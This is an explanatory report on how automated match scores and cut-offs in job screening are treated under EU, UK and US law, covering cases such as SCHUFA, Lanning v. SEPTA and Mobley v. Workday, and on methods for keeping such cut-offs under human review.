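In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case, C-634/21, about who makes a decision that is based on a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative score, and she asked SCHUFA for the information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but treated the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that the lender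 had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, OQ would have to ask the lender how the score worked, which the lender didn't know. The rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA, which did know, to explain it to her.

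A match score can have the same effect. Our recruiter never opens a profile below 75, so a lower score always leads to rejection, a connection at least as strong as the one in SCHUFA. The click weeks later doesn't change this. On that reading, the decision about an applicant with 74 happened when the software calculated her score.

The comparison is limited, though, because SCHUFA was an independent agency that decided for itself how to score people, whereas a recruitment vendor often processes data on the employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection, so responsibility isn't split between two organisations, which was the problem the judgment addressed. The recruiter's 841 rejections would probably still fall under Article 22 because nobody considered those applicants. The judgment matters more when a vendor or job platform scores people for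 its own purposes and sells the results. The Court also didn't say how often a user must follow a score to draw strongly on it, so it is unclear whether a recruiter who follows it in 70% of cases does.

In a later case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that a person can ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. An applicant could use this right to learn which of her details affected her score.

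Employers may soon have to answer such questions from regulators too. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities, chose automated candidate screening for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. National authorities will decide whether to take part. The action will cover the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access to information about them.

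### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a separate EU law, applies to our recruiter's software no matter how carefully she reads the applications. The Act classes AI systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants can't use this exemption. A simple formula whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

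Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The Act names automation bias as something overseers should be able to recognise. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell candidates that they are using the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027.

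The oversight duty doesn't require a person to decide about every applicant. An employer could train a manager to monitor a screening tool, check samples of its rejections and switch it off if something went wrong. This might satisfy the AI Act even if most applicants still received rejections that the GDPR treats as solely automated. Conversely, a recruiter could read every application carefully enough that Article 22 didn't apply, but the employer might still fall short of the AI Act if the recruiter had no training in how the software produces its scores. An employer in the EU therefore has to check its compliance with each law separately.

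### Coverage in New York City, California and Colorado

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so coverage depends on state and city laws. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose score or similar output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

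In the middle situation, a tool isn't covered if the employer gives the match score and three other criteria 25% each, but it is covered if the score gets 28% and the others 24% each. Few recruiters use explicit percentages, so the employer has considerable freedom to describe the weight in a way that avoids the law. The rules also cover a tool only if a computer identified at least some of the inputs or their importance. A score like Nadia's and Tom's, for which an employer chose all the criteria and weights, may therefore fall outside the law even if the cut-off rejects hundreds of people.

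California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover many for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, and those that already use such tools for hiring must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that played a key part in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected.

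Colorado also passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It covers tools that materially influence important decisions, including hiring, and scoring or ranking people can count as influence even when a human makes the decision. Its duties are narrower than those in the 2024 Act, but its coverage is broader than that of California's regulations.

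The practical difference appears if our recruiter starts reading all 1,000 applications but still gives the match score the most weight.

| Law | She opens only profiles with 75 or more | She reads every profile but gives the score the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Solely automated for the 841 she doesn't open | Solely automated only if the score's weight is disproportionate |
| EU GDPR | Very probably solely automated for the same 841 | Uncertain; depends on how strongly she draws on the score |
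| New York City | Covered, if a computer helped to set the inputs or weights | Covered, on the same condition |
| California | Covered, because no human analysed the 841 | Not covered, if she analyses other relevant information and can change the result |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered, because the score influences the outcome |

All five laws can therefore apply to a recruiter who never opens low-scoring applications. They differ in how they treat a score's influence on a recruiter who does read them, which is harder to observe and may be just as important to the applicant.

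The laws also differ in what they require when they cover a tool. New York City requires a bias audit and advance notice to candidates, but doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to a human review. Colorado's new law gives applicants an explanation after an unfavourable decision and lets them correct wrong data and seek human review. In California, a business must notify applicants before it uses the tool, and applicants can ask how the tool reached a decision about them and can generally opt out.

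A California employer can refuse the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer would need some evidence that the match score predicts ability to do the job. Showing that the score matches past recruiters' decisions may not be enough, and a vendor's default cut-off of 75 would add no evidence.

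## Who is liable for the applicants a cut-off rejects

An employer that rejects a suitable applicant has usually broken no US law. Private employers may reject applicants for poor reasons, so someone who scores 68 has no claim merely because the cut-off of 70 was arbitrary. Liability arises when a cut-off excludes a protected group at a higher rate and the employer can't justify the cut-off, or when someone skips a legally required procedure. Much of the case law on unequal rejection rates involves police and fire departments, which had to defend pass marks in court long before software scored CVs.

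### The 1978 standard

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate impact, so a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. Plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative, perhaps a lower cut-off, that causes less disparity and that the employer refused to adopt.

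Under the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, an employer should normally set a cut-off that is "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency" in the workforce. For the payroll job, that means a cut-off that admits officers who can do the work, not only the best on the market.

The Guidelines accept that a higher cut-off may be appropriate if the employer ranks applicants using a properly validated procedure and those below the cut-off would have little or no chance of being hired anyway. Even then, the employer should consider the adverse impact. An employer with 1,000 applicants and ten vacancies might use this to defend a cut-off of 75. If it hires strictly in order of score, an applicant with 70 would not have been hired anyway, so the cut-off makes no difference to her. But if reviewers use other evidence to choose among the 159 people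 who pass, she might have beaten some of them. The employer would also need validation evidence, which few match scores have.

### A timed run in Philadelphia and a written test in Memphis

*Lanning v. SEPTA* concerned a running test for transit police in Philadelphia. From 1991, the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women passed, compared with almost 60% of men, an impact ratio of roughly 0.2. The consultant who designed the test first favoured a stricter standard but lowered it because of its effect on women. Many serving officers also failed the test, and SEPTA promoted some of them.

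SEPTA won at trial, but in 1999 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ordered the trial judge to reconsider. It held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. Evidence that fitter officers perform better wasn't enough, because it would justify almost any cut-off, however high.

SEPTA won again under the stricter test, and the Third Circuit upheld the result in 2002 by two votes to one. The deciding evidence was that people who passed the run met standards for the job 70% to 90% of the time, while those who failed it met them 5% to 20% of the time. The court also noted that most women could pass after moderate training.

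That is strong evidence that the run was relevant, but weaker evidence for a cut-off of 12 minutes. The percentages compare everyone who passed with everyone who failed, so they don't show whether someone who took 12 minutes and 10 seconds would have been a worse officer than someone who took 11 minutes and 50 seconds.

In *Isabel v. City of Memphis*, Black police sergeants challenged a written test for promotion to lieutenant. The city had set the pass mark at 70 and then lowered it to 66, which satisfied the four-fifths rule. In 2005, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still upheld a judgment for the sergeants. Other statistical tests showed a disparity, and satisfying the four-fifths rule didn't override that evidence. The city also had no evidence that a score of 66 separated people who could do a lieutenant's job from people who couldn't, and the test's designer conceded that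 it didn't.

The Third and Sixth Circuits both looked for a link between the cut-off and minimum competence, but they reached opposite results because SEPTA had data on how people below its cut-off performed and Memphis had none. The Second Circuit had been more flexible in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), suggesting that an employer could rely on a professional estimate of the ability required, or at least on a natural break in the distribution of scores. New York had instead set its pass mark to produce the number of police officers it needed.

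Chicago tried a similar approach in 1995 with a firefighters' exam that more than 26,000 people took. The city drew recruits at random from those who scored at least 89. It told people with scores from 65 to 88 that they had passed and were qualified, but that it probably wouldn't call them. A trial court rejected the city's business-necessity defence for the cut-off of 89. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2010, as *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, the dispute was only about whether the applicants had sued in time.

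In the example of 1,000 applicants, with a cut-off of 75 and a correlation of 0.5 between score and suitability, about 47% of the people above the cut-off are suitable, compared with 15% of those below it. That difference is much smaller than the one SEPTA showed. The example also counts only the best fifth of applicants as suitable, while *Lanning* concerns everyone who could do the job. These cases suggest that a court might treat an employer's reliance on the example's figures as the "more is better" argument that the Third Circuit rejected.

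### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government once enforced disparate-impact law in these cases but no longer supports it. The Justice Department had sued SEPTA over the running test. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement.

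On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to Mondaq, the opinion's approach would presume that an aptitude test is job-related, and an employer would be liable only for an irrational or arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job. That would reverse the burden that decided *Isabel*, and Memphis would have had to offer only a plausible reason for testing its sergeants.

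The opinion doesn't bind courts or repeal anything. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that two other federal bodies have since removed the Guidelines from their own regulations, and that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version. The EEOC's version is the one that matters most to private employers. The agency's agenda projected publication in November and an effective date in January 2027. The existing version remains in place until a published rule takes effect.

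Withdrawing the Guidelines removes the instructions for justifying a cut-off, but employers must still justify one that has a disparate impact, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue, courts may still find the Guidelines' reasoning persuasive, and *Lanning* and *Isabel* remain precedents in their circuits. State law matters more now. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and Illinois and New Jersey have rules that specifically address AI in hiring.

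In practice, applicants lose an agency that would investigate for them. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicts that, for criminal-record checks, the EEOC will issue letters permitting people to sue rather than pursue disparate-impact charges itself. An applicant would then have to find a lawyer willing to uncover the cut-off and the selection rates.

### Mobley v. Workday

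In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday, rather than the employers that had rejected him, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, so he had to show that the law applied to Workday itself. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. The law firm Akin explains that it was plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates.

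The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) shows the limits of that theory. If Workday's software applies only criteria that the employer has chosen, Workday is no more liable as an agent than the maker of a spreadsheet program would be if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. A weighted score like Nadia's and Tom's, which uses the employer's own criteria and weights, might be treated like the spreadsheet. A score from a language model that applies its own implicit weights would be harder to treat that way.

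The EEOC's 2023 settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, is an example of an employer bearing liability for a screening rule it was accused of setting itself. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000.

The May 2025 order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. It covers applications since 24 September 2020 that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending the person. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Workday had argued that nobody fitted this description because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin replied that its Candidate Skills Match feature labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said a person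 labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to discuss whether "good" or "fair" could count too, which would affect who could join.

Lin's point about "low" labels matters for cut-offs generally, because Mobley's theory doesn't depend on automatic rejection. Workday said its system couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer, but if a reviewer rejects applicants because their label is "low", the software may still have taken part in the decision.

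In July 2025, Lin ruled that the collective also included applicants processed with AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the previous year. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on different technology.

Workday then challenged the age claim itself. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin rejected that argument. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she also refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately. A higher court could still reverse the ruling after the case ends. A reversal would remove the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

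On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and operates its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she relied on the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. Mobley therefore needn't first prove that each of Workday's customers broke California law. Lin struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it.

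In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they allege that disparities in outcomes exceeded 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women. Many rejections also came soon after the application, often at night or at weekends, which the plaintiffs interpret as a sign of automation.

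A gap of 18 standard deviations rules out chance as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. With a million applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 10% and 9.2% would differ by more than 18 standard deviations, yet the impact ratio would be 0.92. The figure also doesn't identify the cause. A rejection at two in the morning could come from a knock-out question or from a recruiter who scheduled a batch of emails.

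Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 hadn't, yet applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. It asks Lin to dissolve the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in it.

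The comparison between the 112 employers and the others gives good reason not to infer a low score from a rejection, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway. But it is weak evidence that the scores are fair, because similar rejections could have different causes at different employers.

The point about configuration is stronger. The same gap in scores gives a lower impact ratio at a stricter cut-off, so two customers could receive identical scores from a vendor and only one would have a disparity that needed justification. But the gap in scores is common to both, and neither customer created it. In her 2025 order, Lin sided with the plaintiffs on this, holding that whether the AI disadvantages people over 40 is the same question for everyone, however much weight each employer gives the AI. She was then applying a lenient standard, and the only consequence of meeting it was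 that people got a notice. She will look at the evidence more closely at a hearing set for 9 March 2027.

Lin's rulings establish only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, could make Workday liable. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, that it rejected Mobley, or that Workday is its customers' agent. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports the company's response that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

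### Eightfold and the score as a consumer report

In a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik ask the court to treat Eightfold's scores of job applicants as consumer reports, a claim that does not involve discrimination. Both had applied for jobs at companies using Eightfold's software. They allege that Eightfold compiled information about them and scored them from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success in a job, and that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications.

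The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law from 1970, covers reports used in hiring as well as credit. A consumer report can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if an employer will use it to decide whether to hire them. The agency must be a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

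If a match score qualifies as a consumer report, the employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain one and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the score, the employer must give her a copy of the report and a description of her rights. She can dispute mistakes, and the agency must investigate. An applicant who scored 68 would therefore learn of her score, and perhaps find that the software had missed eight years of payroll experience, while the employer could still change its mind. She wouldn't need to show that anyone else in her group had been rejected. Damages for deliberate violations run from $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of loss, which could ruin a vendor that has scored millions of people.

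Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. The source of the data matters legally. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae, which supplied lenders with software for assessing mortgage applications, wasn't a consumer reporting agency because the lenders assembled and evaluated the information. Eightfold would resemble Fannie Mae if its software only compares the employer's applications with the employer's job descriptions. If it adds facts from its own store of profiles, as the plaintiffs allege, it looks more like a consumer reporting agency.

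In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the FCRA, issued guidance saying that algorithmic scores used in hiring could be consumer reports. It withdrew the guidance in 2025. The statute's wording did not change, so the plaintiffs can still make the same argument, but without the agency's support.

### What the vendor, the employer and the reviewer could each have done

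Suppose the vendor's default cut-off is 70, an employer keeps it, and a reviewer rejects everyone below it in bulk. One rejected applicant scored 68 but would have scored 88 if the software had read her CV correctly. The misreading is the vendor's error. The employer accepted a cut-off it had never tested, and the reviewer didn't open her CV, which would have revealed the mistake.

| | What they probably knew | What they could change | What record would show it |
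|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software calculates the score and how it performed in tests | The model, the default cut-off and the warnings to customers | Model versions, validation studies, bias tests and default settings |
| Employer | What the job requires, how many people applied and where the cut-off was | The criteria, the cut-off and the time reviewers have | Changes to settings, the reason for the cut-off, selection rates and later performance |
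| Reviewer | The score, and the application if they opened it | The result for this applicant, if they have authority to override | When they opened the application, any override and their reason |

A vendor often can't see what happens after it delivers a score, so it may not know whether the employer treats a 70 as a suggestion or a cut-off, or how the people hired performed. But it can have access to information it prefers not to use. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, which Candidate Skills Match result an applicant received. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. A vendor that has tests across many customers is also the only one of the three that could notice the same group scoring low everywhere.

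The employer has the weakest excuse for the cut-off. Title VII applies to its selection practices whether it wrote the software or bought it, and it can't avoid that duty by blaming the vendor's default. A contract with the vendor may decide which company ultimately pays, but it can't take away the applicant's claim against the employer. Only the employer can compare the score with later performance at its own workplace, as SEPTA did with its running test. If it never asked the vendor for evidence, it is partly responsible for not knowing the model's faults.

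Reviewers seldom face a lawsuit personally, because federal courts have generally held that Title VII makes the employer liable, not individual managers. Their share of responsibility depends on how much time and authority they had. A reviewer who had 20 minutes for 841 applications, or no permission to advance anyone who scored below 70, was carrying out the employer's decision. One who opened the CV, saw eight years of payroll experience and rejected the applicant anyway made her own decision, which the employer will have to defend.

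In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) conclude from two recent decisions that an employer may win a discrimination case without a court deciding whether it used AI. They add that the employer's account of its screening process can still come under scrutiny. An employer that says a person considered every application needs records to support that claim. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, or until the end of the case if someone files a charge. The EEOC also plans to drop the Guidelines' separate requirement to keep validation evidence and data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. An applicant who learns of her score two years later may be unable to find out who set the cut-off or whether anyone opened her CV.

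## Ways to keep a cut-off under human review

An employer can organise its screening so that a rejected applicant could find out who set the cut-off and whether anyone opened her CV. Reviewers can read the applications nearest the cut-off and a sample of those far below it. The employer can also set the software to leave unclear cases undecided, and can give rejected applicants a right of appeal. These methods take different amounts of time and catch different mistakes. Some are supported by hiring data, others by argument or by experiments in other fields.

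### A review band around the cut-off

A review band is a range of scores around the cut-off in which a person decides each case. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the cut-off is 75 and the standard error is 6.7 points, so a band of one standard error on each side runs from 68.3 to 81.7. About 74 applicants score above the band and advance, the software rejects the 710 below it, and a reviewer reads the 216 applications in between. At five minutes per application, this takes 18 hours.

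Someone with a true score of 68.3 would still pass the cut-off about one time in six if the software scored her again. Widening the band to 1.96 standard errors on each side lowers that chance to one in forty for someone at the band's lower edge, but the band then contains about 421 people, whose applications take 35 hours to read. Less reliable software also needs a wider band. With a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, one standard error is 10.6 points, and even a band of one standard error on each side contains 341 people.

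The band catches fewer false rejections than its size suggests. If score and suitability correlate at 0.3, a plain cut-off of 75 rejects 145 suitable applicants, and the band sends about 34 of them to a reviewer. With a correlation of 0.5, it sends 39 of 126. A band helps applicants who might have reached the cut-off on another day, but most of the suitable applicants rejected in the example score low because the score is a poor measure of suitability, and many of them would score low every time.

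A fixed width also assumes that the software's scores are equally uncertain for every candidate. Nair and colleagues built a prototype that shows how this uncertainty differs between candidates. A recruiter can switch from the usual ranking to one based on each candidate's average rank, and a second table then lists the candidates whose possible ranks vary most. Someone with an unusual career could therefore get a manual review whatever their score.

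Thirty recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers discussed the prototype at a half-day workshop. They liked the idea, but one pointed out that listing candidates separately could make them look doubtful when the doubt is about the software. They also said recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. The workshop didn't test whether the second table leads to better choices.

### The dispute over score banding

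Personnel psychologists have argued about a related idea since 1991, when Wayne Cascio and colleagues proposed score banding. An employer that uses it treats test scores within a certain distance of each other as equivalent. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the original formula:

$$\text{Band width} = C \, s_x \sqrt{1 - r_{xx}} \, \sqrt{2}$$

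Here $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $r_{xx}$ is their reliability, and $C$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because it is used to compare two applicants, and both scores contain error. A review band is used to compare one applicant's score with a fixed cut-off, so the $\sqrt{2}$ is left out.

In the example, the formula gives a band of 18.6 points. If the highest score is 100, the employer would treat the 77 people who scored about 81 or higher as equally qualified. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that when reliability is moderate to low, a band is likely to be wider than the test's standard deviation and include a large share of the applicants. The band in the example is already wider than the standard deviation of 15, although a reliability of 0.8 isn't especially low.

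Much of the controversy over score banding concerns what employers do inside the band, where proponents let them consider workforce diversity. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) sets out the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers. Kevin Murphy, one of the neutral observers, thought it probably better to make diversity an explicit selection criterion, according to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. In a review band, the reviewer's task is instead to look for further evidence about who can do the job.

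Frank Schmidt's objection applies to both kinds of band. He called banding "fatally flawed logically" because it ignores large differences within a band but acts on tiny ones at its edge. With a review band, a person reads the application that scored 68.4 but not the one that scored 68.2. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that this is inconsistent but replies that many other measurement and decision systems have the same flaw, so it can't justify rejecting only banding.

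That reply is fair, but the objection matters more when the score is a weak predictor of suitability. With a correlation of 0.5, an applicant exactly at the cut-off has a 35% chance of being suitable, and one at the lower edge of the band has a 26% chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the chances are 29% and 24%, so the employer has almost as much reason to read an application at the lower edge as one at the cut-off.

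Aguinis and colleagues objected instead that similar test scores don't guarantee similar job performance. Their alternative first calculates how far apart two performance ratings must be for the difference to be reliable, then uses the relationship between test scores and performance to convert that distance into test points. In their example, a structured interview scored out of 5, everyone who scored 4.19 or more was predicted to perform equally well.

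Their bands become very wide when a test predicts poorly. Suppose the match score correlates with performance at 0.3 and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.6. Under their method, with $C$ set to 1, two applicants would have to score about 45 points apart to be treated as different. A band starting at 100 would include more than 600 of the 1,000 applicants.

A 40-point difference still matters to an employer that hires many people, because preferring higher scores improves the average even though the employer can't be confident about any particular pair. The calculation shows how little an employer can infer about a person's future performance from a rejection at 68. Other researchers disputed the method, and Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) replied that employers should use it when they have evidence linking scores to performance and the older formula when they don't. Most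 employers with a match score don't have that evidence.

### A random sample from below the band

The employer can check the 710 applicants below the band by having someone properly read a random tenth of their applications, or 71. If score and suitability correlate at 0.3, about 11 of the 71 should be suitable, which implies that the band misses about 110 suitable people. Reading the sample takes about six hours.

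One sample gives a rough estimate, because by chance it could easily contain as few as 5 suitable people or as many as 17. The employer would then estimate that it had missed 50 or 170. Samples from ten similar vacancies would narrow the range to roughly 90 to 130 per vacancy, so the method is most useful to employers that hire repeatedly for the same job.

The draw has to be random. A recruiter who searches the rejected pile for promising names may find good people, but their number can't be used to estimate how many are in the rest of the pile. The 71 applications from below the band should also be mixed with the 216 from the band so that the reader can't tell which are which, because someone who expects weak applications may judge them weak.

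If the reader thinks a sampled applicant is suitable, the employer should let that person advance. This is fair to the applicant, and it tests the reader's opinion against an interview and perhaps performance in the job. The sample can also show whether the cut-off is in the right place. If applicants in the 60s are suitable about as often as those in the 70s, the employer is rejecting people over a difference in score that has little bearing on suitability.

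Cowgill's field experiment used random selection to measure recruiters' false rejections, and the same method would work for false rejections by software.

### Interviews for applicants the model is unsure about

Reviewers who check a random sample of applicants spend as much time on a clearly unqualified one as on one whom the software can't assess. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed an algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants for whom its estimates are uncertain. It is a type of bandit algorithm, named after slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one, so it is worth trying some of the others.

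The algorithm calculates

$$\text{Score} = \hat{q} + \alpha u$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the predicted chance that an interview will lead to a hire, $u$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. In *Hiring as Exploration*, $\alpha$ is 1.96. Suppose an applicant with a familiar background has a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, which gives a score of 13.9%. Another applicant has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 7% and an uncertainty of 5 points. Her score is 16.8%, so she gets the interview. The result of the interview then goes into the training data, and the algorithm becomes less uncertain about people like her.

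The researchers used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The table compares the recruiters' choices with those of the exploring algorithm and of a conventional model that picks only the applicants with the highest predictions.

| Who chooses | Interviewees who are hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
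|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The model with exploration had a rate of hires per interview five percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but both models did far better than the recruiters.

These are estimates from past records, because the company never used either model. Most of the people the models chose had never had an interview, so the researchers inferred their chances of being hired from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. That is reasonable here, since the recruiters had never met the applicants and had seen little beyond the same résumé information. Other checks gave similar results. For example, among people who did get interviews, those the models preferred were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences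 had almost no relationship with hiring. But "hired" means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so a bias in the company's interviews would count as quality.

The main version of the algorithm used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender. A version without that information still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, and would probably be legally safer in the United States.

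Exploration, which here means interviewing applicants the model is uncertain about in order to learn from the results, needs many applicants and a record of what happened to them. An employer with one vacancy takes the risk of interviewing a less certain candidate and has no later vacancy in which to use what it learned. The model may also be uncertain because a CV is badly formatted, in which case having someone read the CV would take less effort than an interview.

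### Letting the software defer

Software can also return "defer" when it lacks a good basis for advancing or rejecting someone. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on answers that a language model wrote to interview questions for software engineering, customer support and operations jobs. Some answers were designed to leave out the information needed to judge the candidate.

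The simplest of the four approaches scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An average of at least 3 meant "advance", 1.5 or less meant "do not advance", and anything in between meant "defer", which is effectively a review band. The second approach classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The third added a check that the quotations supporting the classification appeared in the answer. The fourth also required the same decision on three differently worded versions of an answer if they appeared to mean the same thing. The table shows the results for the 216 answers in the final test.

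| Approach | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference | Answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Evidence classified | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 16 |
| Evidence and quotations checked | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) | 21 |
| Evidence, quotations and wording checked | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) | 32 |

Scores alone produced the lowest rate of disagreement but deferred the most answers to someone else. Any method can make fewer mistakes by deferring more cases, so each column is informative only alongside the other. At these rates, an employer with 1,000 applicants would have about 290 cases to review under the first approach and 150 under the last.

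In the final test, the wording check did only slightly better than deferring the same number of answers at random would have. It deferred 11 more answers, but the original decision had agreed with the reference in 10 of them. In all 10, the software had advanced two versions of the answer and deferred the third, and the check then deferred all three. The check was more useful in an earlier round, when the original decision had disagreed with the reference in 11 of the 26 extra deferrals.

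The reference decisions are doubtful because AI helped to produce them, mostly models from the same family that had generated the answers, and no independent human experts checked them. Agreement with these decisions could therefore reflect tendencies that related models share. Alsayed also wrote the final test scenarios after seeing the earlier results, and acknowledges that the study can't show whether deferral improves hiring.

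Distinguishing negative evidence from insufficient evidence is still useful. If a payroll applicant's CV doesn't mention tax rules, she may not know them, or she may not have thought to include them. A low rating treats both cases alike, whereas a deferral could prompt someone to ask her. The study didn't include a step for asking applicants, and without one, deferred applicants may wait until the vacancy closes.

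### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on a score if the software hides it until they have recorded their own judgement. A reviewer reads the application, rates it on the job criteria and saves the ratings. The score then appears, and she may change her decision, but the software keeps both versions. She also needs the applications in random order, because a list sorted by score shows which candidates scored higher.

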